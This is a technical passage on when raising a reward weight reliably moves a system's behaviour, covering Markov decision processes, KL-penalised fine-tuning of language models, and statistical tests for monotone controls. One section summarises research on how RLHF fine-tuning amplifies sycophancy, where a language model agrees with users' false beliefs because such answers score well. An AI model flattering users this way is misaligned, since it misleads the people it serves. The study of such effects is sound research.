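The operator of a steerable system changes a weight, not a state. *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (Light, 2020) gives conditions under which the best action in every state rises with a parameter of the reward, such as this weight. The theorem keeps the four conditions and adds that higher actions must make better states more likely. The available actions may depend on the state, but a better state can only add actions above the existing ones. The parameter must also have increasing differences with both the action and the state. When the parameter is the safety weight,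 this last requirement means that the immediate safety reward must never fall as the action or the state rises. The sensor example meets all of these conditions.

The proof works backwards from the end of the run. Suppose that, with some number of steps left, raising the weight adds more to the value of a better state than to that of a worse one. In the sensor example, clean sensors at the last step are worth 2 more than dirty ones at a weight of 1, 5 more at a weight of 2, and 12 more at a weight of 4. Careful driving makes clean sensors more likely, so a higher weight increases the future benefit of care. It also increases the immediate benefit, because care adds safety now. Q therefore has increasing differences between action and weight, and the best action rises with the weight. To repeat the argument one step earlier, the value after choosing the best action must have the same property.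 This follows from a lemma that requires increasing differences between each pair of state, action and weight. In an endless run, the value functions converge as the horizon grows, and the property holds in the limit.

The pavement example fails these conditions whichever action counts as higher. Going slowly leads to a worse state, and going fast lowers the immediate safety reward. The first action in the example still moves in only one direction, so Light's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

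Light also proves that the best action rises with the discount factor under the four conditions and the same requirements on transitions and menus. A control for patience is therefore safe in this setting.

A policy that is more careful in every state may not produce more careful driving over a run, because the weight also changes which states the robot visits. Light's theorem also shows that the expected action rises with the weight at every date, from any starting state. Suppose the robot starts with dirty sensors and the operator raises the weight from 2 to 2.5. At both weights, the rule for the second step is to drive carefully if the sensors are clean and briskly if they are dirty. But at the higher weight the robot drives carefully at the first step, which raises the probability that it drives carefully at the second from 0.1 to 0.2.

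This part of the theorem depends on the policy rising with the state. Suppose a different robot drives carefully only when its sensors are dirty. If a higher weight makes it more careful at the first step, and this cuts the chance of dirty sensors from 0.8 to 0.3, the probability of careful driving at the second step also falls from 0.8 to 0.3. An inspector who averaged the robot's speed over the afternoon might conclude that raising the weight makes the robot less careful, even though it is at least as careful as before in every state.

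Light's theorem applies to actions that are single numbers. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves a version for actions and states with several parts, but requires the reward and the transitions to be supermodular in all the parts together. Precautions that substitute for each other can therefore still break the monotonicity guarantee, including when the robot takes one now and the other later.

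### Why the weaker conditions often fail over time

Single crossing and quasisupermodularity are enough in a one-shot problem, but Light uses the stronger conditions. Smith and McCardle's *Structural Properties of Stochastic Dynamic Programs* explains why such conditions suit dynamic problems. Solving a Markov decision process means adding the immediate reward to an average of future values, choosing the best action, and repeating, possibly indefinitely. The paper studies properties that are preserved when functions are added, multiplied by a positive number, or taken to a limit, such as being increasing, convex or supermodular.

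Single crossing and quasisupermodularity don't carry over to decisions that unfold over time, because addition doesn't preserve them. As the weight rises, the immediate and future gains from careful driving can each change sign only once while their sum changes sign twice, as happened with the average over wide and narrow streets. Smith and McCardle point out that a property must be preserved under such sums if it is to hold for every discount factor.

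If the value rises with the state for each action, it still rises with the state after the robot picks the best action. Supermodularity, however, has to hold jointly over states and actions to be preserved when the robot makes this choice. Its opposite, submodularity, which describes substitutes, can be lost even when it holds jointly. A designer therefore can't handle substitutes just by reversing all the inequalities.

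The weaker conditions do work when the only link between steps is the cost of changing the action. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) study a decision maker who incurs a cost when moving from last period's action to a new one. They assume that the payoff in each period is quasisupermodular and satisfies single crossing, and that making any part of an adjustment smaller never raises its cost. The cost can otherwise take almost any shape, including a fixed cost for any change. If a parameter rises and stays at its new level, some optimal path remains between the old best action and the new one in every period. Under additional assumptions, the path also never reverses direction.

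For the robot, this could apply to a following distance that it adjusts gradually to avoid jerky movements. If the distance doesn't affect what the robot encounters later, a higher safety weight moves the distance in the right direction even while the robot is still adjusting it. Dekel and colleagues find the same direction of change when a series of short-sighted decision makers chooses the path, although they may adjust more slowly.

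### Interval dominance in Markov decision processes

Krishnamurthy replaces the two supermodularity conditions with conditions based on interval dominance, which compare only neighbouring actions. The gain from moving up one action in a better state must be at least some positive multiple of the gain in a worse state, and that multiple must not fall for higher actions. The probabilities of reaching better states must satisfy a similar condition with the same multiples. Supermodularity is the special case in which every multiple is 1.

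Using the same multiples for rewards and transitions avoids the problem with addition. Once the multiple is fixed, the condition is a linear inequality, so the sum of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it.

One of Krishnamurthy's examples has four states, three actions and these rewards:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 18 |
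| 3 | 22 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Moving from action 1 to action 3 gains 2 in state 2 but loses 2 in state 3, so the rewards violate single crossing. But moving from action 1 to action 2 changes the reward by −8, 6, 1 and 4 in the four states, which satisfies the new condition with a multiple of 1/6, since 1 is one sixth of 6. Moving from action 2 to action 3 changes it by −4, −4, −3 and 2, and a multiple of 1 works. The example's transition probabilities allow any multiple up to 1, so both multiples are allowed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is action 1 in the lowest state, action 2 in the middle two and action 3 in the highest.

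Krishnamurthy also gives a simpler test that suffices when the first two textbook conditions hold. Each pair of neighbouring actions must have a cut-off state below which the lower action earns at least as much as the higher one and leads to states at least as good. Above the cut-off, the same must be true of the higher action.

These results concern the state and don't carry over directly to the weight. The proof compares two states using the same value function for the future, but changing the weight changes the value function itself. A designer who wants a guarantee about weights therefore still needs something like Light's theorem.

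### Checking the conditions in a learned environment

*Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes* (2017) describes the four textbook conditions as easily checked. This is true for small models with known probabilities, such as models of machine replacement or inventory management. Another of Krishnamurthy's examples has 201 states and three actions. Checking the supermodularity condition on its transitions takes about 80,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

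A robot that navigates by camera has no such table, and it isn't clear how to order its states. For example, a street with a dog and no cyclists is neither better nor worse than one with a cyclist and no dogs. If 20 independent features describe a street and "better" means at least as good on all of them, we can rank only about one in 524,000 random pairs of streets.

Some conditions are easier to satisfy when there are fewer pairs to compare, but stochastic dominance becomes more complicated. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* explains that the better distribution must give at least as much probability to every upper set. An upper set is a set of states that includes all the states above its members. Six yes-or-no features produce 64 states but more than 7.8 million upper sets. Algorithms can avoid listing them all, but they still need the transition probabilities.

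In a learned environment, the transition probabilities are usually unknown. To check that the transitions are supermodular, a tester has to compare two differences, which means estimating four probabilities for each comparison. If all four are near 0.3, estimating the gap between the two differences to within 0.01 takes about 34,000 visits to each of the four combinations of state and action. Many comparisons in a realistic model will also be close to ties, where even a small error can reverse the answer. For a network that acts on camera images, checking the conditions over the whole state space is impractical.

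Grouping similar states produces a smaller model that a designer can check, but the guarantee then applies to that model and not to the real environment. Theorists also tend to prove monotonicity for one class of problem at a time. For example, *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (2026) shows that if restarting a partly hidden process is optimal in one state, it is also optimal in every higher state. The proof relies on a partial order of the states and on transitions that preserve it.

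The conditions are more useful for parts of the robot with few states and measurable transitions. A manufacturer could record how quickly the sensors get dirty at each speed, check the conditions against those measurements, and promise that a higher safety weight never makes the robot postpone cleaning. The promise would hold only if the decision to clean had little effect on the rest of the run, or if the model included those effects.

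## Language models trained with a penalty for leaving a reference model

A language model also makes a long series of decisions, because it writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often fine-tune it to maximise a weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Despite the long series of decisions, this objective has a short formula as its exact solution. The formula gives the direction in which the model's behaviour shifts when a reward's weight changes, without any need to order states. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that the penalty can also prevent unstable behaviour and overfitting to the reward model.

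### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, let π0(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y, and ri(y) the reward of that response on objective i. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σy π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. The fine-tuned model π maximises

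E[Σi wi·ri(y)] − b·KL(π‖π0)

where b > 0 is the strength of the penalty. (Papers differ in notation, and some write β for b while others write it for 1/b.) The solution is

π_w(y) = π0(y)·exp(Σi wi·ri(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. This is called exponential tilting. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that the same form appears in statistical physics and control theory, and that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

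The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Σi wi·ri(y) = b·log(π_w(y)/π0(y)) + b·log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

b·log Z − b·KL(π‖π_w)

for any model π. The choice of π doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero if π equals π_w and negative otherwise. So π_w is the only best policy, and ties can't cause trouble. The exponential also splits into one factor per reward, which is why developers can combine reward-specific models at decoding time.

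### How fast each reward moves

When the weight on objective i rises slightly, the probability of response y changes at the rate π_w(y)·(ri(y) − E[ri])/b. Responses that score above the current average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Multiplying by rj(y) and adding up over all responses gives

∂E[rj]/∂wi = Cov(ri, rj)/b

For the objective's own reward, ri, this is Var(ri)/b, which can't be negative. A different reward rises if it tends to be high on the responses where ri is high, and falls if it tends to be low on them.

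Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a medicine, and the reference model is equally likely to give a full answer, a refusal or a partial answer. Let b be 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Probability at weights (0, 0) | Probability at weights (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.506 |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.186 |

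Raising the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 increases expected helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.66 and reduces expected harmlessness from 0.50 to 0.34. The variance of helpfulness is 0.17 at weight 0 and 0.15 at weight 1, which is consistent with the 0.16 rise in expected helpfulness. The two rewards always add up to 1 here, so the covariance between them is the negative of the variance of helpfulness.

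Without the penalty, any positive weight on helpfulness would make the model give the full answer every time. With the penalty, expected helpfulness rises gradually as that weight increases, and a larger b makes the rise more gradual. At a helpfulness weight of 1, expected helpfulness would be 0.52 if b were 10 and 0.997 if b were 0.1.

The expected value of a reward strictly rises with its weight as long as the reference model sometimes gives responses that differ in that reward. The strict guarantee that fails for the delivery robot's three behaviours therefore holds here. It holds for each prompt, not just on average across prompts, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. But the effect may be tiny. If the reference model refuses a question 99.9% of the time, a moderate weight on helpfulness will barely lower the refusal rate.

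These rates are the second derivatives of b·log Z, the best penalised score at each weight vector. Dymetman proves that log Z is convex and that its slopes are the expected rewards. The graph of the best penalised score against a weight is therefore a smooth curve, unlike the robot's graph, which was a line with bends.

A developer can estimate the rates before any fine-tuning by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them. For positive weights, the samples need reweighting, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does by giving each response a share proportional to exp(reward/b).

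### Shifts along a scale of responses

Texts are easier to compare if they can be placed on a scale, such as the number of warnings they contain. Suppose the harmlessness reward r(y) never falls as the number of warnings rises. Increasing the harmlessness weight by d multiplies the probability of each response by exp(d·r(y)/b) and by the same constant. This combined factor also never falls as the number of warnings rises, so the distribution moves up in the likelihood-ratio order, which is the strictest of the guarantees about distributions.

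In the medicine example, the ratios rise with helpfulness, from 0.56 for the refusal to 0.92 for the partial answer and 1.52 for the full answer. If a filter later blocks full answers, a model with the higher helpfulness weight will still give partial answers more often, relative to refusals, than one with the lower weight.

Rewards usually vary among responses with the same number of warnings. The ratio for each number of warnings is then proportional to the average of exp(d·r/b) over those responses, weighted by their old probabilities. The likelihood-ratio order requires this average to rise with the number of warnings. A rise in the average reward isn't enough, because a few responses with very high rewards can dominate an average of exponentials.

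### Side effects on other behaviour

The covariance rule applies to any feature of a response, including ones that no reward model measures directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that fine-tuning changes the frequency of any behaviour by its covariance with exp(r/b) under the starting model, divided by Z. When the reward has only a weak influence, this change is roughly the behaviour's covariance with the reward, divided by b.

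The two covariances can have opposite signs. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Correcting responses all score 1 for helpfulness. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, but one in ten is charming and scores 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, so a small weight on helpfulness makes agreement less common. With b at 1, agreement falls from 50% to 48% at a weight of 0.25, then starts to rise at a weight of about 0.27 and reaches 70% at a weight of 1, because the charming responses have become common. Expected helpfulness rises throughout. A developer can therefore predict the sign of a side effect at the current weights, but needs to recompute it along the way when making a large change.

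Shapira and colleagues also tested the sign on real reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and compared their average rewards. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from an instruction-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Best-of-N sampling reweights the starting model's responses by their rank instead of an exponential of their reward, so the result supports the covariance idea more than the exact formula.

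### Normalised weights can fail with two objectives

Requiring two weights to sum to one preserves the guarantee without the penalty, but can break it with the penalty. Suppose responses score 0 or 1 on r1, the second reward is r2 = 2·r1, the reference model produces both kinds of response equally often, and b is 1. The probability of a response that scores 1 is e²/(1 + e²) at weights (0, 1) and e/(1 + e) at weights (1, 0), so expected r1 is 0.88 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Moving all the weight to r1 therefore lowers expected r1, even though the same kind of response scores higher on both rewards and the model is exactly optimal.

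This happens because the weights determine both the balance between the rewards and their combined strength relative to the penalty. Together, the rewards favour the better response by w1 + 2·w2, which falls from 2 to 1 as weight moves from the second reward to the first.

If w2 = 1 − w1, raising w1 by a little also lowers w2 by the same amount, so the own reward changes at the rate

dE[r1]/dw1 = (Var(r1) − Cov(r1, r2))/b

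When the slider shifts weight from r2 to r1, expected r1 falls if Cov(r1, r2) is greater than Var(r1). In the example, the covariance is twice the variance of r1 at every weight. In terms of the correlation ρ and the standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the condition is ρ·σ2 > σ1. The slider therefore fails when the two rewards mostly agree and r2 has a much wider spread than r1. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and a negative covariance makes expected r1 rise faster as its weight increases. In the medicine example, moving the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) raises expected helpfulness from 0.34 to 0.66.

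A slider with normalised weights does guarantee that the difference E[r1] − E[r2] never falls, because this difference changes at the rate Var(r1 − r2)/b. In the failing example, the difference rises from −0.88 to −0.73.

Equalising the variances of the rewards prevents the slider from lowering the expected value of the reward it moves toward. If σ1 = σ2, the covariance can't exceed the variance, because a correlation can't exceed 1. In the example, halving r2 makes the two rewards identical, so the slider has no effect. However, the variances must be equal under the current policy for each prompt, and developers usually rescale a reward once for a whole dataset. Suppose three equally likely responses score 0, 2 and 3 on r1 and 0, 1 and 3 on r2. Under the reference model, both variances are 1.56 and the covariance is 1.44. But at weights (0, 1), with b still 1, the model gives the top response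 84% of the time, and the covariance is 0.52, which exceeds r1's variance of 0.43. Moving to (1, 0) lowers expected r1 from 2.76 to 2.64. A larger b would prevent this fall by keeping the model close to the reference, where the variances are equal.

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the scale of each reward affects its influence on a weighted sum. In their alternative, each training step tilts the current policy separately for each objective, then fits the new policy to a weighted mixture of the results. The method can set the strength of each tilt by limiting the tilted policy's KL divergence from the current one, so multiplying a reward by 10 makes no difference. If every objective has the same limit, the policy tilted for r1 has the highest expected r1 that the limit allows, so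 giving that policy more weight in the mixture can't lower expected r1 in that step. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole training run, because runs with different weights start their later steps from different policies.

Controls that change one unnormalised weight at a time still work, as long as the software keeps b fixed and doesn't divide the weights by their sum. Closeness to the reference model is in effect a third objective with weight b, so rescaling the other weights proportionally works only if b shrinks with them. In the failing example, moving from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) would then also halve b, and expected r1 would rise from 0.88 to 0.95. But b would reach zero when all the weight was on one objective, and nothing would then keep the model near the reference.

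### The penalty as an adjustment cost

A fine-tuned model is penalized for moving away from a starting point, much like the decision makers in Dekel, Quah and Sinander's theory of adjustment costs. Their basic theorem covers a single move away from the old best choice after the parameter rises. If the payoff is quasisupermodular and satisfies single crossing, the choice still moves up, apart from ties, as long as the adjustment cost is "minimally monotone". This means that cancelling all the downward parts of an adjustment never raises the cost, and neither does cancelling all the upward parts.

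The condition can hold even when any change must be at least a minimum size. One of their examples that violates it is a firm that can swap price lists between its shops for free but must pay to print new ones. Raising one shop's price while lowering another's may cost nothing, because the shops can swap lists, but raising the first price alone requires printing a new list.

The proof compares the new choice x' with the join of x' and the starting point. The join undoes every downward move. Quasisupermodularity and single crossing make the join's payoff at least as high as that of x', and minimal monotonicity makes its cost no higher. So the join is also a best choice, and no part of it is below the starting point. Dekel and colleagues also prove that minimal monotonicity is necessary for the result to hold for every payoff that meets the other conditions.

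For a language model, the choice is a distribution over responses ranked on a scale, and its components are the probabilities of a response at or above each level. One distribution is higher than another if it first-order stochastically dominates it. Dekel and colleagues show that KL divergence from the starting distribution is minimally monotone in this order. They use this result to study wishful thinkers, who choose pleasant beliefs about their future income but incur a KL penalty for departing from realistic ones. Wishful thinkers save less as a result. They tilt their beliefs towards good outcomes much as fine-tuning tilts a model towards high rewards.

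The theorem applies to a model whose weights start at zero. At zero weights every policy has the same weighted reward, so the reference model is a best choice. If the reward rises along the scale, giving it a positive weight moves the distribution up. But the theorem compares the new choice only with the starting point, so it can't be used to rank a model at a weight of 0.5 against one at a weight of 1 when both are penalized for their distance from the same reference.

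Topkis's theorem fills this gap. KL divergence from the reference is submodular in this order, so subtracting it leaves a supermodular objective. If the reward rises along the scale, increasing its weight from any value to a higher one raises the distribution. When the model can choose any distribution, the tilting formula gives the stronger likelihood-ratio result. Topkis's theorem also applies when the model must choose from a menu of distributions that forms a lattice. The adjustment-cost theorem is useful for other penalties because its condition on costs, minimal monotonicity, depends only on how costs rank. The condition therefore also holds for the square of the KL divergence or a hard limit on it.

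KL divergence fails the stronger condition behind Dekel and colleagues' results on gradual adjustment, which is that making any part of an adjustment smaller never raises its cost. In one of their examples, the starting distribution gives probability 1/3 to each of three levels. Moving up to (1/4, 0, 3/4) costs 0.54, but moving further up to (1/8, 1/8, 3/4) costs only 0.36, because the reference model would rarely avoid the middle level altogether. Their Le Chatelier principle, under which a costly adjustment never goes past the choice that would be best without the cost, therefore doesn't apply to KL divergence in general. Suppose that these three distributions are the only ones available, that they score 0, 1.1 and 1.0 at the new weights, and that b is 1. The model would choose the distribution that scores 1.1 if there were no penalty, but with the penalty it chooses the one that scores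 1.0, which is further up.

### From the formula to a trained model

A network uses one set of parameters for all prompts and weight vectors, so it can't set the probability of every response separately. It also learns from a limited number of samples. Developers often train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser for the penalised objective, and lists reward model fitting, sampling, credit assignment and variance control among the parts that can affect the outcome.

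The proof of the formula also gives the size of the resulting error. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that any model's penalised score is exactly b·KL(π‖π_w) below the best one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this shortfall regret, and it is the optimality gap e in the earlier bound. Under that bound, the own reward can fall by at most (e + e')/d when its weight rises by d.

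The penalty provides a second bound that doesn't depend on d. Pinsker's inequality limits how far averages can differ between two distributions when their KL divergence is small. It implies that the average of a reward between 0 and 1 differs from its ideal value by at most √(e/(2b)). If b is 1 and both gaps are 0.01, each average is within 0.07 of its ideal value, so the own reward can't fall by more than 0.14, however small the change in weight. At d = 0.01, the older bound would allow a fall of 2. The gap is hard to measure because it depends on Z, a sum over every possible response. A developer can estimate Z from samples of the reference model, but when b is small, a few rare responses may make up most of the sum.

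*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that developers often adjust the penalty strength b during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If a separate model is trained for each weight vector and each meets the same target exactly, training selects all of them from the same set of policies, and the two-inequality proof applies to the weighted rewards alone. Normalised weights are then safe again with two objectives. But the target usually applies to an average over prompts, so the guarantee also holds only on average. Raising the weight on helpfulness may require a larger b because of prompts where helpfulness varies a lot, and the larger b can lower helpfulness on other prompts. A preference-conditioned model trained with one value of b for all weight vectors lacks this guarantee, so normalised weights can still fail.

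Some methods also change the objective. He and colleagues, for example, treat the weights partly as targets and penalize the model for missing them. While this penalty is active, the effective weight on each reward depends partly on how far the reward's average is above or below the requested number, and the training algorithm keeps recalculating the balance between the two terms, so the simple variance rule no longer describes how the model responds to the number in the prompt.

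Even for a perfectly trained model, the guarantee can fail because of how responses are decoded. The formula describes responses sampled from the model's own probabilities, but many applications pick the most likely next token each time. Suppose a higher helpfulness weight makes "Yes" the most likely first word because many good answers begin with it, but the most likely continuation is a poor answer. Sampled responses would improve on average, but a user who always gets the most likely continuation would get a worse answer than before.

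## How to test a trained system for monotonicity

The theorems apply to optimal systems, but a trained network is only approximately optimal, and usually nobody can measure how far it is from optimal. A manufacturer that wants to promise monotonicity therefore has to run the network at different weights and compare the results. It should test the version that customers will use and, for a language model, use the same decoding settings.

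### Fixing the promise and the paths

Before running the test, the tester writes down whether the guarantee concerns returns, actions or distributions of actions, whether it holds on average or for each input, and how large a fall would matter. Setting that threshold later would make it tempting to call an observed fall harmless. If users can change the weights during a run, the test has to include such changes, because a test with fixed weights would not reveal a delayed response. When De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, their agent responded after a short delay because part of its network retains information from earlier steps.

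For the return promise, each path through weight space raises one weight and keeps the others in fixed ratios. One path isn't enough when there are three or more objectives, because a robot may respond well to a rising safety weight when economy and comfort count equally, and badly when economy counts for more. A tester could raise the normalised safety weight from 0.1 to 0.9 along three paths, with economy-to-comfort ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. At a safety weight of 0.6, the weights for safety, economy and comfort would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). For a language model with a penalty for leaving its reference model, the tester should change one unnormalised weight and hold everything else fixed. For a slider between two presets, the tester should follow the path the product uses and measure the score under the far preset's weights.

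The test should include settings that were not used to train the network. For example, the language model in He et al. was trained on eleven preset weight vectors, so a tester should also try weights halfway between them. Small steps between settings are needed to find local dips, and comparing distant settings shows whether the control has any effect.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the tester runs n independent episodes at each of two settings. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return from one episode to the next, and δ the smallest fall worth detecting. The required number of episodes per setting is

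n = 2σ²·(z_α + z_β)²/δ²

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. To detect a fall of 0.1 when the standard deviation is 1, the tester needs 2 × 2.487²/0.01, or about 1,240 episodes per setting. Each average then has a 95% error bar of about ±0.056. Detecting a fall of 0.05 would take four times as many episodes.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues average results over 2,048 episodes at each weight vector in Tetris and 128 in a multiplayer battle game. By the same formula, these sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.08 standard deviations in Tetris and 0.31 in the battle game. In Snake, they average over four episodes, each with 256 snakes. Snakes in the same world compete for food and collide with one another, so the four episodes don't provide 1,024 independent observations.

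Detecting changes in rare events takes much larger samples. If a higher safety weight raised the collision rate from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 62,000 runs per setting to have the same chance of noticing the increase.

Reusing the same random seeds at both settings can reduce the number of episodes needed. The robot then meets the same weather and pedestrians at each weight, so the difference between its two returns varies less than it would with unrelated runs. If paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, the tester needs a fifth as many episodes, or about 250 per setting. In a simulator, weather and pedestrians should each have their own stream of random numbers, because with a single stream, one extra braking manoeuvre could shift the sequence and change everything that follows. For a language model, the equivalent is to use the same prompts at both settings.

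Testing a guarantee for each input takes many more responses. With unpaired samples, checking 100 prompts separately at two settings to the original precision would take 248,000. Testing groups of inputs, such as wide and narrow streets, would take fewer. If narrow streets make up 1% of ordinary runs, the tester should choose them deliberately, because collecting 1,240 of them by chance would take about 124,000 runs.

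A manufacturer that wants to support its promise should require evidence that no fall exceeds the tolerance, because a test with too small a sample can miss even a large fall. On a slider with eleven positions, the lower confidence bound on each of the ten changes between adjacent positions must be above −0.1. Each bound can use the 5% level without correction for multiple comparisons, because the slider passes only if all ten do. About 2,740 episodes per setting give a robot whose return is flat at least an 80% chance of passing. The tester should also compare positions further apart, because ten falls of 0.09 would each be within the tolerance but would add up to 0.9.

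### Measures based on rank

Two research groups have proposed scores that summarise a whole set of weights in one number per objective or per system. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. They run the policy at 30 equally spaced weight vectors, rank these by the weight on one objective, rank them again by the return on that objective, and calculate

ρ = cov(R(W), R(V)) / (σ_R(W)·σ_R(V))

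where R(W) and R(V) are the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the ranks agree completely, 0 if there is no association and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. They suggest Kendall's coefficient as an alternative when monotonicity is the only assumption. Without ties, it is the share of pairs of settings that are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of resource-allocation problems for preference-conditioned policies, propose an ordering score. The calculation has four steps:

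1. Choose an objective and sweep its weight upwards, drawing the other weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Run the policy at each weight vector and record the value it achieves on the chosen objective.
3. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the weights and these values, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for further samples and for every objective, and average the results.

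With a linear rescaling, an ordering score of 0.5 means no association. Averaging over objectives can hide a reversed control. If two objectives respond perfectly and the third responds in exactly the reverse order, the average ordering score is 0.67. De las Heras Molins and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each objective separately.

### Why the usual scores can't detect direction

Hypervolume is the most common score for multi-objective systems. It measures the region of return vectors above a chosen reference point that at least one of the system's behaviours matches or beats on every objective. For the delivery robot's original three behaviours, with (0, 0) as the reference point, this area is 52. The calculation doesn't use the weights at which the robot chose each behaviour, so a robot whose control is reversed gets the same score.

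The weakness of expected utility, as described earlier, is that it assumes the system picks the best of its behaviours at each weight. The table compares the original robot with a reversed one at safety weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The reversed robot drives slowly at 0.2 and fast at 0.8.

| Measure | Original robot | Reversed robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervolume | 52 | 52 |
| Expected utility | 7.23 | 7.23 |
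| Average weighted score it earns | 7.23 | 4.43 |
| Spearman correlation for safety | 1 | −1 |

Jiang and colleagues also report the proportion of a policy's solutions that are not dominated by any of its other solutions. This shows whether the policy is reliably efficient, but both robots would score 100%.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the weight vector and the return vector, so it uses their pairing and would give the reversed robot a lower score than the original. However, it ignores which side of the weight vector the returns fall on. Suppose one robot's returns are (1.8, 9.2) at weights (0.4, 0.6) and (9.2, 1.8) at (0.6, 0.4), while another's are (6, 4) and (4, 6) at the same weights. The first robot overreacts in the right direction and the second responds in the wrong direction, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.92 at both settings.

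### Where the rank measures fall short

Both rank measures let the other weights vary freely, so with three objectives even a perfect optimiser can score below the maximum. Suppose a robot can earn any non-negative returns on safety, economy and comfort whose squares add up to at most 1. Its best returns are then proportional to its weights.

| Weights (safety, economy, comfort) | Safety return | Rank of weight | Rank of return |
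| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.63 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.82 | 3 | 4 |
| (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.77 | 4 | 3 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.90 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and Kendall's is 0.6, even though the robot makes no mistakes. If economy and comfort had equal weights in every row, the safety return would rise at every step and both correlations would be 1. Jiang and colleagues varied the Dirichlet distribution's parameter on two problems with five objectives and found that the average ordering score stayed fairly stable. That is reassuring about the choice of parameter, but every distribution they tried still changes the ratios among the other weights.

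Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call a model strongly monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output, whatever happens to the other inputs. It is weakly monotone if this holds while the other inputs stay fixed. The problem arises because the return promise is weak monotonicity in the unnormalised weights, whereas the rank measures reward something closer to strong monotonicity. A tester can correct this by calculating the rank correlation separately along each path with fixed ratios.

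Ties cause a smaller distortion, even with two objectives. The original delivery robot, tested at safety weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 because its safety return takes only three values. The correlation is undefined for a completely unresponsive policy because its returns don't vary. De las Heras Molins and colleagues omit undefined values, but a tester should report them as cases where the control doesn't work.

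A high rank correlation can also hide a serious fall. If a robot's safety return rises across 30 settings except that two neighbouring ranks are swapped, the correlation is 0.9996, whether the fall is 0.01 or 4. Jiang and colleagues intend their score to ignore magnitudes, so that it doesn't depend on the units of each objective. But someone relying on the safety control needs to know how large the worst fall is. The significance tests that de las Heras Molins and colleagues report don't rule out a serious fall either, because they test the hypothesis of no association. That hypothesis can be clearly rejected even when a system responds in the wrong direction over part of the range.

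### A test from revealed preference

The tester can learn more from the same data by scoring each setting's behaviour under every other setting's weights. Suppose a policy returns (4, 4) at weights (1, 1) and (3.8, 5) at weights (2, 1). Only the first weight has risen, so the inequality (w' − w)·(J' − J) ≥ 0 requires the first return not to fall. It has fallen by 0.2, so the policy can't be optimal at both settings.

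| Behaviour | Score at weights (1, 1) | Score at weights (2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen at (1, 1): returns (4, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Chosen at (2, 1): returns (3.8, 5) | 8.8 | 12.6 |

The second behaviour is better under both sets of weights, so the fault is at (1, 1), where the policy earns 8 but could earn 8.8. An engineer who saw only the fall in the first return might have retrained the network at (2, 1), where the data show no fault. Whenever raising one weight lowers the corresponding return, at least one of the two settings must fail this comparison, because if both passed, adding the two comparisons would give the inequality.

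The comparison can be statistically clearer than the fall. If the two returns are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the tester runs 1,240 episodes per setting, then the fall of 0.2 is about 5 standard errors from zero and the shortfall of 0.8 is about 14.

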